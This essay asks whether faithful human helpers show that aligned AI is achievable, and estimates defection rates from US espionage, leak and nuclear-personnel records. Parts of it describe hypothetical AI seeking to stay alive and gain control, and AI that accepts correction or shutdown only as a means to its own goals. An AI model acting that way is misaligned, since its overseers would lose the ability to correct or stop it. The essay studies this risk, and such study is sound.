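# Trusted human helpers as evidence that AI alignment is achievable

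## The argument from faithful human helpers

People routinely trust others with money, secrets, weapons and their own safety. A firm gives its bookkeeper the password to the bank account, a government lets a clerk read its war plans, and an old man signs his affairs over to a niece. Most of the time, as far as anyone can tell, these helpers do the job and take nothing. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this as evidence that artificial minds could be faithful helpers too. The argument belongs to the field of AI alignment, which studies how to get AI systems to do what people want.

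In economics, a principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf someone else acts. A helper is a person or AI system that has access or authority in order to serve a principal.

The argument has force because many alignment researchers expect capable AI to turn on its principals. According to Fortune (2025), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that a smart AI would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works from neuroscience, also expects ruthless AI. But he admits in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that people who share his view need to explain why humans so often behave otherwise. Bookkeepers want to stay alive, and most would like more money, so anyone who holds that a clever mind with its own goals must betray its principal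 has to explain why bookkeepers usually don't.

### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some people reliably help others whose interests differ from their own.
2. Human minds are physical systems, and a learning process shaped their motives.
3. What a learning process can bring about in one physical system, it can bring about in another that people build.
4. So reliable helpfulness is attainable in a built mind.

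The argument depends heavily on the helper and the principal having different interests. If a helper gains whenever the principal gains, self-interest is enough to explain the help. Wages and the threat of prison complicate matters, since an employee may serve faithfully because a career's salary is worth more than anything they could steal, or because they fear being caught. The argument needs people who stay faithful when they would gain from betrayal, and whose reasons for doing so would still hold in a different setting.

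Byrnes has gone back and forth on whether people's helpfulness depends on the fear of being caught. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) presents the dispute as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and ashamed, so he might not hold back if no one could ever find out. The optimist answers that people also take pride in their virtues, and will try to look good even to a cartoon character, who can't reward or punish them. If the pessimist is right, the record of faithful human helpers is evidence more about what principals can observe than about helpers' motives.

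Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's picture of the brain as two interacting systems. One learns from experience over a lifetime, much as an artificial neural network does. The other is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and reward signals that steer the learning. On this picture, a good upbringing is not enough. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (2022), Byrnes points to people who lovingly raised wolves and chimpanzees in human families, in stories that often end with someone losing a limb. Repeating the human result therefore requires the right reward signals as well as the right experience, and Byrnes grants that nobody yet knows exactly how the human signals work.

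Defenders often support the step from brains to machines with an analogy to flight. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and the Wright brothers applied the principle in a machine. The comparison seems fair, although people had watched birds for thousands of years before they learned to fly themselves.

### Three conclusions

An argument that something is possible because an instance of it already exists is an existence proof. Human helpers are an instance of something, but writers use them in support of three rather different conclusions:

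1. A reliably helpful artificial mind is possible.
2. People can produce one on purpose.
3. People can produce one with a failure rate that they know to be low.

One faithful helper is enough to show that such faithfulness is possible. Suppose a night nurse looked after a rich and confused patient for thirty years, had free access to the safe, and never stole anything. Her case would show that a physical system can have that disposition, even if many other nurses steal. It is less clear how far this proof extends to minds unlike hers. Byrnes separates two routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Designers might directly choose what the system should aim at, which he calls "controlled AGI", or they might install drives modelled on human social instincts. He classes obedient AI assistants as controlled systems and writes that nature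 offers no existence proof for systems of that kind.

Deliberately producing a faithful helper requires a method. Parents, armies and banks have all tried to make people loyal, with mixed results, even though they started with brains that already had human drives.

Someone about to give an AI access to a safe would want to know that the failure rate is low, and the nurse's thirty honest years are almost no help with that. They are consistent with a world in which one nurse in a million steals, and with one in which all but one do. Estimating the rate requires counting both faithful and unfaithful helpers, and a count of humans gives the rate only for humans. Byrnes says the result would carry over to an AI only if the AI fell within the range of human variation in every respect. He is confident that it won't, and concludes that designers will need a much harder argument, built on a detailed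 understanding of how drives and experience combine.

### Intent alignment, corrigibility and defection

Alignment researchers have more precise terms than "reliably helpful". Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at the AI company OpenAI, gave the best-known definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which says an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He has since called this property intent alignment. His model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the operator wants. If the assistant buys apples because they don't know the operator prefers oranges, they are still aligned. Knowing more would make them a better assistant without making them more aligned. Christiano uses the assistant to explain his definition, not as evidence that anyone can build an aligned AI.

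Corrigibility is a helper's willingness to let the principal correct it, retrain it or shut it down. The closest equivalent at work is an employee who shows an auditor the accounts and returns the keys without protest on their last day.

Both terms concern motives, which nobody can count, but court records and personnel files document acts. The relevant act is defection, a helper's knowing use of entrusted access against the principal's interests or instructions. This excludes honest error and incompetence, so a bookkeeper who accidentally pays an invoice twice has not defected, but one who sends the second payment to her own account has. A clerk who leaks documents out of conviction has also defected, even if the clerk was right, because the definition depends on what the principal wants. Security staff call a helper with legitimate access an insider, and they call the danger that an insider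 will defect the insider threat.

A helper can have a clean record without being intent-aligned. For example, a resentful guard might be willing to sell the keys to anyone who made an offer, but never receive one. He would be recorded as faithful even though he is not trying to serve his principal. A low defection rate shows how helpers behaved under the temptations and supervision they actually faced, but it is weaker evidence of what they wanted.

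### Who draws which conclusion

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) is an early source of the optimism about alignment, though not of the argument from human helpers. Christiano considers an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. These include a preference that the AI remain open to correction, so when the overseer presses the off switch, the AI turns off simply because the overseer wants it off. Such an AI doesn't need to have the overseer's values exactly right. Even with a rough idea of them, it can work out that the overseer would want it to understand them better, and when it builds a successor, it will prefer one that is closer to what the overseer wants. Errors therefore tend to shrink from one generation to the next. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, since designers only have to start somewhere inside it. He contrasts this AI with one that has long-term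 values of its own and accepts correction only as a means to them. In that case, a slight difference in values makes the AI and its overseer adversaries.

Christiano concluded that researchers could already write code "reasonably likely to solve the problem (though not knowably)", so he did not claim that anyone could know it had worked. He also granted that an AI that has to learn corrigibility may fail in situations its training did not cover. He mentioned humans only in an aside in the essay.

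The comparison with human helpers is more explicit in Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu thinks a powerful AI could probably learn corrigibility, "especially given that many humans seem able to learn some version of it". He describes people who care about the truth, know they have blind spots and look for them, and he imagines an assistant with the same attitude towards being helpful. Zhu offers this as an aid to intuition, and he also reports Christiano's admission that corrigibility may turn out to be neither safely learnable nor robust.

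Christiano again used humans as an example in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the very pessimistic alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He suggested that training an AI is more like animal breeding than natural selection. He thought that humans bred for corrigibility and friendliness would quite likely have both traits, at least within the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully managed the breeding, it might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of current humans. The argument bears on whether corrigible and friendly agents can be produced, but it is a thought experiment and gives no success rate more specific than "quite likely".

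In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope made the fullest case for learning from actual people. Researchers had been using idealised mathematical agents to study how to design an AI that would want to make real diamonds. Turner, who wrote up the case, pointed out that some people already care about diamonds, so there must be a true causal story of how they came to do so, whereas there is no guarantee that studying idealised agents will lead anywhere. He compared humans to protein computers brought by an alien, who says its people solved alignment some time ago by training such computers. The alien has forgotten how they did it, but can leave a few billion of the computers behind. Alignment researchers would surely make taking them apart their first priority.

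Turner and Pope thus take it as given that alignment is possible and hope to learn how to produce it by understanding the mechanism, rather than arguing from a human success rate. Turner explicitly rejected the argument that because alignment works well for dogs and people, it may work for systems slightly smarter than people. Pope did find encouragement in how much people differ. Picking the most caring person out of 1,000 applies very little selection, about ten bits (2^10 is 1,024), and he took the large difference it makes as a sign that whatever generates human kindness could produce more of it. This inference has some merit, but it depends on someone being able to identify the most caring person, which employers find hard.

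*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* leans further towards the view that faithful AI helpers will be easy to produce. To follow instructions well, an AI has to simulate what people want, and on this hypothesis a mind that can do so already has most of the machinery for wanting to satisfy them. Ordinary progress in AI would then bring much of alignment with it. But a con artist also has an excellent model of what people want, without wanting to satisfy them. The evolutionary explanation of human kindness raises a similar doubt. Kindness helped our ancestors win allies, but so can a reputation for keeping bargains, and another learner under the same pressure might develop the reputation without the kindness.

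Hinton says a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He prefers this model for AI to that of an executive assistant, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*. But he also said he did not know how to build such an AI, Entrepreneur reported, so his example offers hope that alignment is possible but no method for achieving it. Byrnes takes a similar position in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He reasons that if people can act in ways that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, but what code would give them the motives is an unsolved problem.

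None of these writers claims that the human record gives a known low failure rate for AI, and none sets out the whole argument from premises to rate. The internet forum discussion *Observation* illustrates this gap. The original poster would trust most people, "maybe 50-95%", not to press a button that benefited them but killed all other humans, and wondered whether alignment might then be fairly easy. When questioned, the poster said only that this was "possible". Another participant pointed out that if 5 to 50 per cent would press the button, then 1 to 10 out of 20 such AIs would. Both relied on a guess, but the second participant estimated how many helpers would fail, which a principal with many helpers needs to know. Christiano told the interviewer Daniel Filan (2021) that a bad employee is not a poor comparison for a misaligned AI, except that there might be ten such employees for every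 living person.

### How to calculate a defection rate

A defection rate is the number of defectors divided by the number of helpers at risk, over a stated period. The usual form is per person per year:

known rate = D ÷ (N × T)

D is the number of known defectors, N the average number of helpers at risk and T the number of years. Some defectors escape discovery, and the part of all defections that nobody discovers or records is the hidden share, h. If h is one half, every known case stands for two real ones. In general:

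corrected rate = D ÷ (N × T × (1 − h))

Suppose a hypothetical agency with 100,000 staff finds 20 defectors in 10 years, a known rate of 2 per 100,000 staff per year. If half of all cases stay hidden, the true rate is 4 per 100,000 per year, or roughly 1 person in 830 over a thirty-year career.

Each input to the estimate can be wrong. The rate should count only employees with access worth abusing. If only 20,000 of the agency's staff can open the files, and all 40 defectors are among them, the rate for that group is 20 per 100,000 per year, and including the other 80,000 employees understates it. Defectors are also discovered late. A clerk who began selling documents in the third year may not be caught until the fifteenth, so the latest years of any record look cleaner than they were. Chance also affects how many are found. An agency with the same underlying risk could easily have found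 12 defectors in the decade, or 31.

The hidden share is usually the largest source of error in the estimate, because nobody can observe it directly. An analyst has to infer it from surprise audits, late confessions, or old cases revealed when an archive opens. With the same 20 known defectors, a hidden share of 90 per cent would raise the agency's rate to 20 per 100,000 per year, and one of 99 per cent would raise it to 200.

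A collection of caught offenders, however thorough, doesn't by itself establish a rate of offending. Suppose a historian assembles the files of 100 embezzlers convicted over 20 years. If they came from a workforce of 50,000, the known rate is 10 per 100,000 workers per year. If they came from a workforce of 5 million, it is 0.1. The files don't show how many coworkers stole nothing or how many stole and kept their jobs. They can still show how the embezzlers who were caught operated and how long they lasted.

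A collection of faithful helpers has the same defect. If someone chose the night nurse as an example because she was honest, her thirty years without a theft put no upper limit on the defection rate. Even if her employer had chosen her at random and would have noticed any theft, a yearly defection rate of 9.5 per cent would leave a 1 in 20 chance of thirty years without one, since 0.905^30 is about 0.05. Ruling out a yearly rate above 4 per 100,000 by the same standard would take about 75,000 years of nursing without a theft.

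## Spies among people with US security clearances

About four million people hold US security clearances, so together they complete 75,000 person-years of trusted service in about a week. A clearance is permission to see classified information. Applicants go through a background investigation and sign a binding promise not to disclose what they learn. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Some Top Secret holders can also see sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is mostly intelligence material under extra restrictions. Foreign governments want these secrets and have occasionally paid fortunes for them, so clearance holders have opportunities to gain from betrayal.

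### The known spies

In 1986, a year after the FBI arrested the Navy spy John Walker, the Defense Department founded a research centre on personnel security, which has built a database of American spies. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) uses this database to describe 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related crimes against their own country. She relied on open sources such as court papers, newspapers and biographies. Courts convicted most of the 209, but she also included people who defected, killed themselves or received immunity before a trial, if the evidence against them was clear. She sorted them by the year their crimes began.

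| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 |
| Had a recruiter | 33 | 27 | 27 |
| Caught before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |
| Money the sole or main motive | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties the sole or main motive | 15 | 13 | 24 |

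The share with a clearance fell from 75 per cent in the first group to 55 per cent in the last, partly because prosecutors began to treat more kinds of conduct as espionage. Across all three periods, 62 people had no clearance when they began spying. Twenty-one of them worked with an accomplice who had one. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, copied out notes her husband brought home from the State Department and passed papers to Cuban agents. Another 16 passed only unclassified information, which can also be a crime under US law.

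Money was the strongest motive in every period, but by the last one divided loyalties were almost as strong. Herbig uses that term for people who put another country or cause before the United States. Her coders had to infer motives from published accounts, which she admits is subjective, and many people had several motives. A wish for recognition played some part in 18 of the 67 recent cases, compared with 2 of the 68 earliest. Coercion had almost disappeared. Of the 50 recent spies whose earnings are known, 34 received nothing. Many spies thought they were helping someone. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside US military intelligence, told the court that she had felt "morally obligated" to help the island defend itself.

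Most of the 67 recent spies volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited just 16, and friends and relatives recruited another 11. People like the resentful guard, who would sell the keys if asked, show up in the records only when a recruiter finds them, so we can't tell from these figures how many other clearance holders would have agreed if a foreign officer had asked.

The FBI sometimes poses as a foreign agent and makes the offer itself. Robert Hoffman, a submarine specialist who had retired from the Navy, came to its attention after he travelled to Belarus and boasted online that he had visited the president. An undercover agent then wrote to him as "Vladimir" from Russia, promising good pay for technical help. Hoffman agreed within hours and later left three batches of secrets in a hollow tree. But the FBI picked him because he already looked suspicious, so his answer is poor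 evidence of how an ordinary sailor would respond.

### One known case per three million years of service

To calculate a defection rate, the 30 recent spies without a confirmed clearance have to come out, which leaves 37. Fourteen had Top Secret clearances with SCI access, 12 had Top Secret without it, and 11 had Secret. The period from 1990 to 2015 covers 26 years. If an average of 4.3 million people held clearances, then:

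4.3 million × 26 = 111.8 million person-years

37 ÷ 111.8 million = 0.00000033 per person per year

That is about one known case for every three million years of service, or 0.033 per 100,000 people per year. At this rate, roughly 1 person in 100,000 would start spying during a thirty-year career and later become known for it.

The figure of 4.3 million is partly a guess. Nobody reported regularly on the whole clearance system before the Obama administration, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. The first official count, for 2010, was 4.2 million, but Security Magazine reported that it left out people who were eligible for access but weren't using it. Including them, the total was 4.7 million. *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (Aftergood, 2015) records a peak of 5.1 million in 2013 and a fall to 4.5 million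 within a year. For October 2015, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* gives 4,249,053 people, of whom 2,865,402 had access to secrets. Two years later, the same office's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* gives 4,030,625, of whom 2,831,941 had access.

Later official data are less trustworthy. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), GAO, Congress's auditor, checked 28 statistics on the size of the cleared workforce at seven agencies and found 14 inaccurate and another 10 incomplete.

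The rate doesn't change much with the assumed number of clearance holders. If 5.1 million people had held clearances throughout, it would be one case per 3.6 million person-years. If we count only people with actual access, at about the 2015 level, it would be one per 2 million. Even an average of 2 million clearance holders, less than half of any official total, would give one per 1.4 million.

Chance matters about as much, because 37 is a small number of cases. It is consistent with an expected number from about 26 to 51, or between one per 4.3 million and one per 2.2 million. A broader count would also include six more people in the recent group who had lost their clearances by the time they began spying. They passed on secrets that they remembered or had kept, and so abused access that the government had entrusted to them. Including them would make the rate one per 2.6 million.

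Known spies were about five times as common among people with Top Secret clearances as among those with Secret clearances, even though the government investigates the Top Secret group more thoroughly. Top Secret holders account for 26 of the 37 spies, and official counts since 2011 put the number of holders at between 1.3 and 1.5 million. Taking 1.4 million as the average, there was one known new spy per year among them, or one per 1.4 million person-years. The 11 spies with Secret clearances came from a population of about 2.9 million, or one per 6.9 million person-years. The most likely reason for the difference is that Top Secret holders had more to sell, though security staff may also watch them more closely and catch a larger share of the spies among them.

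A looser comparison with the general public shows the same pattern. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, collected 1,485 identified spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019. He put the yearly chance that a person would spy and be found out at 1 in 13.1 million for native-born Americans and 1 in 2.2 million for foreign-born residents. His definition is much wider than Herbig's, since illegal arms exports make up most of his cases of espionage against the government. These figures don't show that Americans without clearances are more loyal than those with them, because most people without clearances have no secrets to betray.

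### Spies who took decades to find

These rates count only known spies, and Herbig has no doubt that there are others. John Walker began selling Navy codes to the Soviet Union in 1968, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1985. By then he had made more than a million dollars and recruited a friend, his brother and his son. His former wife had turned him in, and he might have continued for years if she had not.

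Montes spied for about as long. Marta Velazquez, a fellow graduate student who was already working for Cuba, recruited her in 1984. The next year they travelled to Cuba on false passports for training, which included practice for polygraph tests. Montes became the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the FBI arrested her in September 2001. The FBI learned about Velazquez only when its agents questioned Montes, and Velazquez soon left for Sweden. The government kept Velazquez's indictment sealed until 2013, thirty years after she began working for Cuba, so anyone counting spies from open sources in 2012 would have missed her.

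Victor Manuel Rocha went undetected for even longer. Prosecutors say he began working for Cuba in 1973. He joined the State Department in 1981 and later became US ambassador to Bolivia. The FBI arrested him in December 2023, after he boasted of his work to an undercover agent posing as a Cuban contact. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence. Herbig's list does not include him because it ends in 2015.

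The dates on that list can be used to estimate how many spies such a count misses. Fifty-eight of the people on it began spying between 1954 and 1979, a period as long as 1990 to 2015. By the end of 1979 the authorities had caught or identified only 37 of them. (The match with the 37 recent clearance holders is a coincidence.) The other 21 were discovered later, some more than 25 years after they began. A historian who did Herbig's work in 1980 would therefore have missed 36 per cent of the cases now known from that period.

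If the same share of recent cases was still undiscovered in 2015, the true number of clearance holders who began spying in those 26 years is 58, and the rate is one per 1.9 million. This correction would be too large if investigators have become quicker since the 1970s, as they may have. It could also be too small, because it leaves out spies who are never caught. Late discovery also distorts the figures on how long spies last, since a clerk who began in 2005 and was still spying undetected in 2015 couldn't be in Herbig's data. This may explain part of the fall from 37 to 18 per cent in the share who spied for five years or more, which Herbig calls heartening.

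Nobody knows the full hidden share, so it is best to try several values.

| Share of cases known | Clearance holders who began spying, 1990–2015 | Yearly rate, all holders | Yearly rate, Top Secret holders | Chance over 30 years, all holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37 | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Half | 74 | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| A tenth | 370 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
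| A hundredth | 3,700 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The last row would require about 140 new spies every year, which is hard to believe. When the Soviet bloc collapsed, East German files and Russian defectors exposed old agents. If there had been a hundred hidden spies for every known one, many cases should have followed, but only 9 of the 58 people who began spying between 1954 and 1979 surfaced after 1989, or 10 with Rocha. This check is weaker for Cuba and China, whose files remain closed, and most Russian files are closed too. Soviet cables that American codebreakers read in the 1940s are also a reason for worry, because they referred to hundreds of sources in the United States, few of whom ever stood trial.

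Colleagues do little to reduce the share of spies who stay hidden. Clearance holders must report suspicious behaviour by coworkers, but Herbig cites earlier research from her centre that found they very rarely do. A hidden share between a half and nine tenths seems reasonable, though there is little evidence for the upper end.

### Leaks and prosecutions since 2015

Several people who began spying or leaking in the last period Herbig studied came to light only after her count ended. Peter Debbins, later an Army Special Forces officer, started meeting Russian intelligence officers in 1996, and the FBI arrested him in 2020. It also arrested Alexander Ma that year, a former CIA officer who had given secrets to China in 2001. It caught Jerry Chun Shing Lee, another former CIA officer, in 2018, eight years after he began dealing with Chinese intelligence. Daniel Hale, who gave a reporter documents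 about drone warfare, remained free until 2019.

New spies have also appeared. Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, tried to sell submarine reactor designs to a foreign government, which passed his letter to the FBI. Mariam Thompson, a military linguist in Iraq, gave the names of American informants to a man with ties to Hezbollah. Two sailors, Jinchao Wei and Wenheng Zhao, and an Army intelligence analyst, Korbein Schultz, sold military information to Chinese contacts for about $12,000 to $42,000 each. In January 2026, a judge sentenced Wei to more than 16 years in prison.

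Other clearance holders gave secrets to the public. Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), sent a news site a report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Joshua Schulte copied the CIA's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks published in 2017. Henry Frese, a military intelligence analyst, passed secrets to two journalists, one of whom he was dating. Jack Teixeira, a young airman, posted hundreds of pages in an online chat group, apparently to impress his friends. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, leaked documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran in 2024. In January 2026 prosecutors charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor, with passing classified material to a reporter.

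Leaving out Perez-Lugones, that makes ten people who held clearances, began spying or leaking after 2015 and went to prison. At the 1990 to 2015 rate, eleven years would produce about 16 known cases. The ten are only the better-known examples, and some people who began in these years are surely still undetected, so there is little sign that the rate has fallen. Leakers now make up a larger share, half of the ten compared with 7 of the 67 people in Herbig's last group.

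### What the espionage figures leave out

Espionage is only a small part of defection. Under the main espionage laws, prosecutors generally have to prove that the person meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or had reason to believe the information could be used that way. They can charge only people they have identified, and they often settle for a lesser charge because the evidence falls short or to avoid discussing secrets in open court.

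Herbig reports that agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department between 2005 and 2009. The department opened 26 investigations, identified 14 suspects and indicted none of them. If each leak came from a different clearance holder, and about 4.3 million people held clearances, the rate was one leaker per 140,000 person-years, roughly twenty times the known rate of espionage. The true rate of defection could be higher, since by some counts there are hundreds of leaks a year. It could also be lower, because some leaks come from senior officials who have the government's approval to test a policy on the public, and those leaks aren't defections.

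Some people misuse secrets without giving them to an enemy or a newspaper. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took home a huge number of classified files over about twenty years. He went to prison for keeping them, though prosecutors never showed that he had passed any on. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, lent notebooks containing classified information to his biographer and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2015.

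In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told the Senate about 12 confirmed cases in the previous decade of staff deliberately misusing surveillance systems, several of them to look up a lover or spouse. That is about one case a year at an agency with tens of thousands of employees, a rate at least a hundred times that of known espionage. Some of the cases came out only because the culprits confessed.

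In 2015, the share of clearance reviews that ended in revocation ranged from 0.1 per cent at the State Department to 2.3 per cent at the NSA, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. These figures are thousands of times higher than the espionage rate, but they mostly measure things other than betrayal, since an agency can revoke a clearance because of debts, heavy drinking or a foreign relative. A principal who worries only about secrets reaching a foreign power can start from one known case in three million and adjust for undetected cases. A principal who objects to every deliberate misuse of access should expect a rate at least ten times higher, though there is no good data for calculating it.

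## Staff with access to nuclear weapons and materials

Most clearance holders work with documents, but a much smaller group of Americans guards, repairs and moves nuclear weapons, or would fire them in a war. The military watches these people unusually closely and publishes how many it removes, though not every removal is a defection.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

The military calls its system the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) classifies positions by access and technical knowledge. Submarine commanders, bomber pilots and missile crews hold "critical" positions because they can reach a weapon and know enough to damage or launch it. Crane operators and many guards hold "controlled" positions because they have access but not the technical knowledge. The PRP does not cover cooks and clerks who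 have no access, even if they work on the same base. It does cover people who handle launch codes and anyone who could single-handedly divert a large amount of bomb material.

A certifying official, normally the unit's commander, decides whether to accept each candidate. Candidates for critical positions must be eligible for a Top Secret clearance, and those for controlled positions must be eligible for a Secret clearance, usually based on an investigation from the past five years. Medical staff review the candidate's health records, and the official reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. Everyone in the programme takes drug tests, and some people in nuclear command and control also take random polygraph tests.

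The official must then keep observing the people they have certified, and those people must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. An Air Force colonel explains in Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its Personnel Reliability Program* that these standards also apply off duty. The commander may have to consider an unpaid debt, a bereavement or an arrest for drunk driving.

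If a concern looks temporary, the commander can suspend someone from nuclear duties for up to three months, extendable to a year in total. A pilot taking strong painkillers might lose nuclear duties for a week without having done anything wrong. Decertification is more serious and requires written reasons and a review by a more senior official, with the outcome going on the person's permanent record. It is automatic for anyone who has dealt drugs or ever taken a drug that can cause flashbacks. People who lose certification over alcohol can apply to return after treatment and a year of aftercare.

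### What 66,000 decertifications measure

Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, collected the Defense Department's annual figures. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, gives these totals:

| Year | Decertified | People in the PRP | Share decertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 5,128 | 119,625 | 4.3% |
| 1976 | 4,966 | 115,855 | 4.3% |
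| 1977 | 4,973 | 118,988 | 4.2% |
| 1978 | 5,797 | 116,253 | 5.0% |
| 1979 | 5,712 | 119,198 | 4.8% |
| 1980 | 5,327 | 114,028 | 4.7% |
| 1981 | 5,235 | 109,025 | 4.8% |
| 1982 | 5,210 | 105,288 | 4.9% |
| 1983 | 5,085 | 104,772 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 3,766 | 103,832 | 3.6% |
| 1985 | 3,293 | 101,598 | 3.2% |
| 1986 | 2,531 | 97,693 | 2.6% |
| 1987 | 2,524 | 94,321 | 2.7% |
| 1988 | 2,294 | 82,736 | 2.8% |
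| 1989 | 2,392 | 76,588 | 3.1% |
| 1990 | 1,900 | 66,510 | 2.9% |

That makes 66,133 decertifications in about 1.65 million person-years, or 4 per cent a year. The programme has since shrunk. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) counts 10,603 people in the PRP at the end of 2016, plus 36,464 members of the Air Force's security forces, who by then had a separate reliability programme.

Commanders gave these reasons for the decertifications between 1975 and 1990:

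| Reason | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court martial, conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

Few of these people can have been defectors. A sailor who smokes marijuana on leave has broken a rule, but he hasn't used his weapons access against the Navy. The court-martial category may include some thefts or leaks, but the published totals don't list them separately. Among Top Secret clearance holders, there is one known case of espionage per 1.4 million person-years. At that rate, a group of this size would have produced about one known spy in the whole period.

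The decertification rate also changes with policy. It fell by almost half between 1983 and 1986, and Abrams thinks the main cause was the military's introduction of drug testing and "zero tolerance" in 1981. The rate depends on individual commanders too. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) describes a company commander at an Army missile site who for three months ignored a request for a drug detection programme, because he knew he was unlikely to get replacements. A stricter officer with the same soldiers would have reported a higher rate.

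The Energy Department, which builds the weapons, had a parallel programme for its own staff. Most people who left it had retired, changed jobs or run into paperwork delays. According to the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001), generally fewer than 5 per cent of each year's removals between 1992 and 2000 were related to loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. The department later replaced this programme with one intended, according to the Federal Register (2004), to identify people whose judgment may be impaired, for example by illness or drugs.

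Abrams infers from the 1990 figure that the nuclear forces contained at least 1,900 unstable people at any one time. This seems too strong, since the figure includes people with a poor attitude, which is not the same as instability, and commanders were removing the people they counted. But the PRP did miss some very disturbed men. In January 1989 a young marine shot himself in a guard tower at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. For weeks he had talked about suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam, but nobody had reported it. A year later, by the official account, a missile technician from the same base killed two crewmates, a shop clerk and himself. People around him knew that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and called himself a trained assassin, but his superiors never heard about it. Both men were PRP-certified, and neither is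 known to have tried to misuse a nuclear weapon.

### The two-person rule

The military doesn't let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon, partly because screening misses some unreliable people. Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Commanders can grant interim certification to someone whose background investigation is still under way, but the Department of Defense forbids them to pair two people with interim certification.

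Launch procedures extend the same idea. In 1991, firing a land-based missile required an authorisation code and separate decisions by four officers in two underground control centres. Any other centre in the squadron could send a command to block the launch.

The rule offers most protection when one person's defection makes the other's no more likely. But coworkers can conspire. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which might have been enough for a bomb. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes this case and cites a database of crimes at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, about 10 per cent of which involved several insiders working together. Yet when researchers surveyed nuclear security experts in most of the countries that hold bomb material,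 none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

An outsider can also defeat the rule by putting pressure on both people at once, even if neither is disloyal. The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland had a vault that only two managers together could open. In 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage and stole £26 million.

A more ordinary problem is familiarity. Two people who have shared a workroom for years tend to trust each other, and sooner or later one of them leaves the other alone there, for example to smoke.

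### Smirnov, Koeberg, Doel-4 and Ivins

Leonid Smirnov, a long-serving employee of the Luch plant at Podolsk, near Moscow, had access to highly enriched uranium through his job. In 1992 he stole about 1.5 kilograms of it, taking a little at a time when his colleagues were out of the room. He wanted to buy a new stove and refrigerator, according to Camp and Williams's *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, which compares his case with six others at nuclear and radiological sites. The plant's accounts allowed for some loss in processing, so his small thefts didn't stand out. The police found the uranium only by luck, when they picked him up with acquaintances they suspected of a different theft.

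Rodney Wilkinson had a temporary contract at the Koeberg nuclear power station in South Africa. He stole its plans and took them to the African National Congress, which was fighting apartheid, and the ANC trained him to attack the plant himself. He then got a second temporary job there. In 1982, before the plant had begun operating, its security staff failed to find his explosives, and he set them off on the steel lid of a reactor's pressure vessel.

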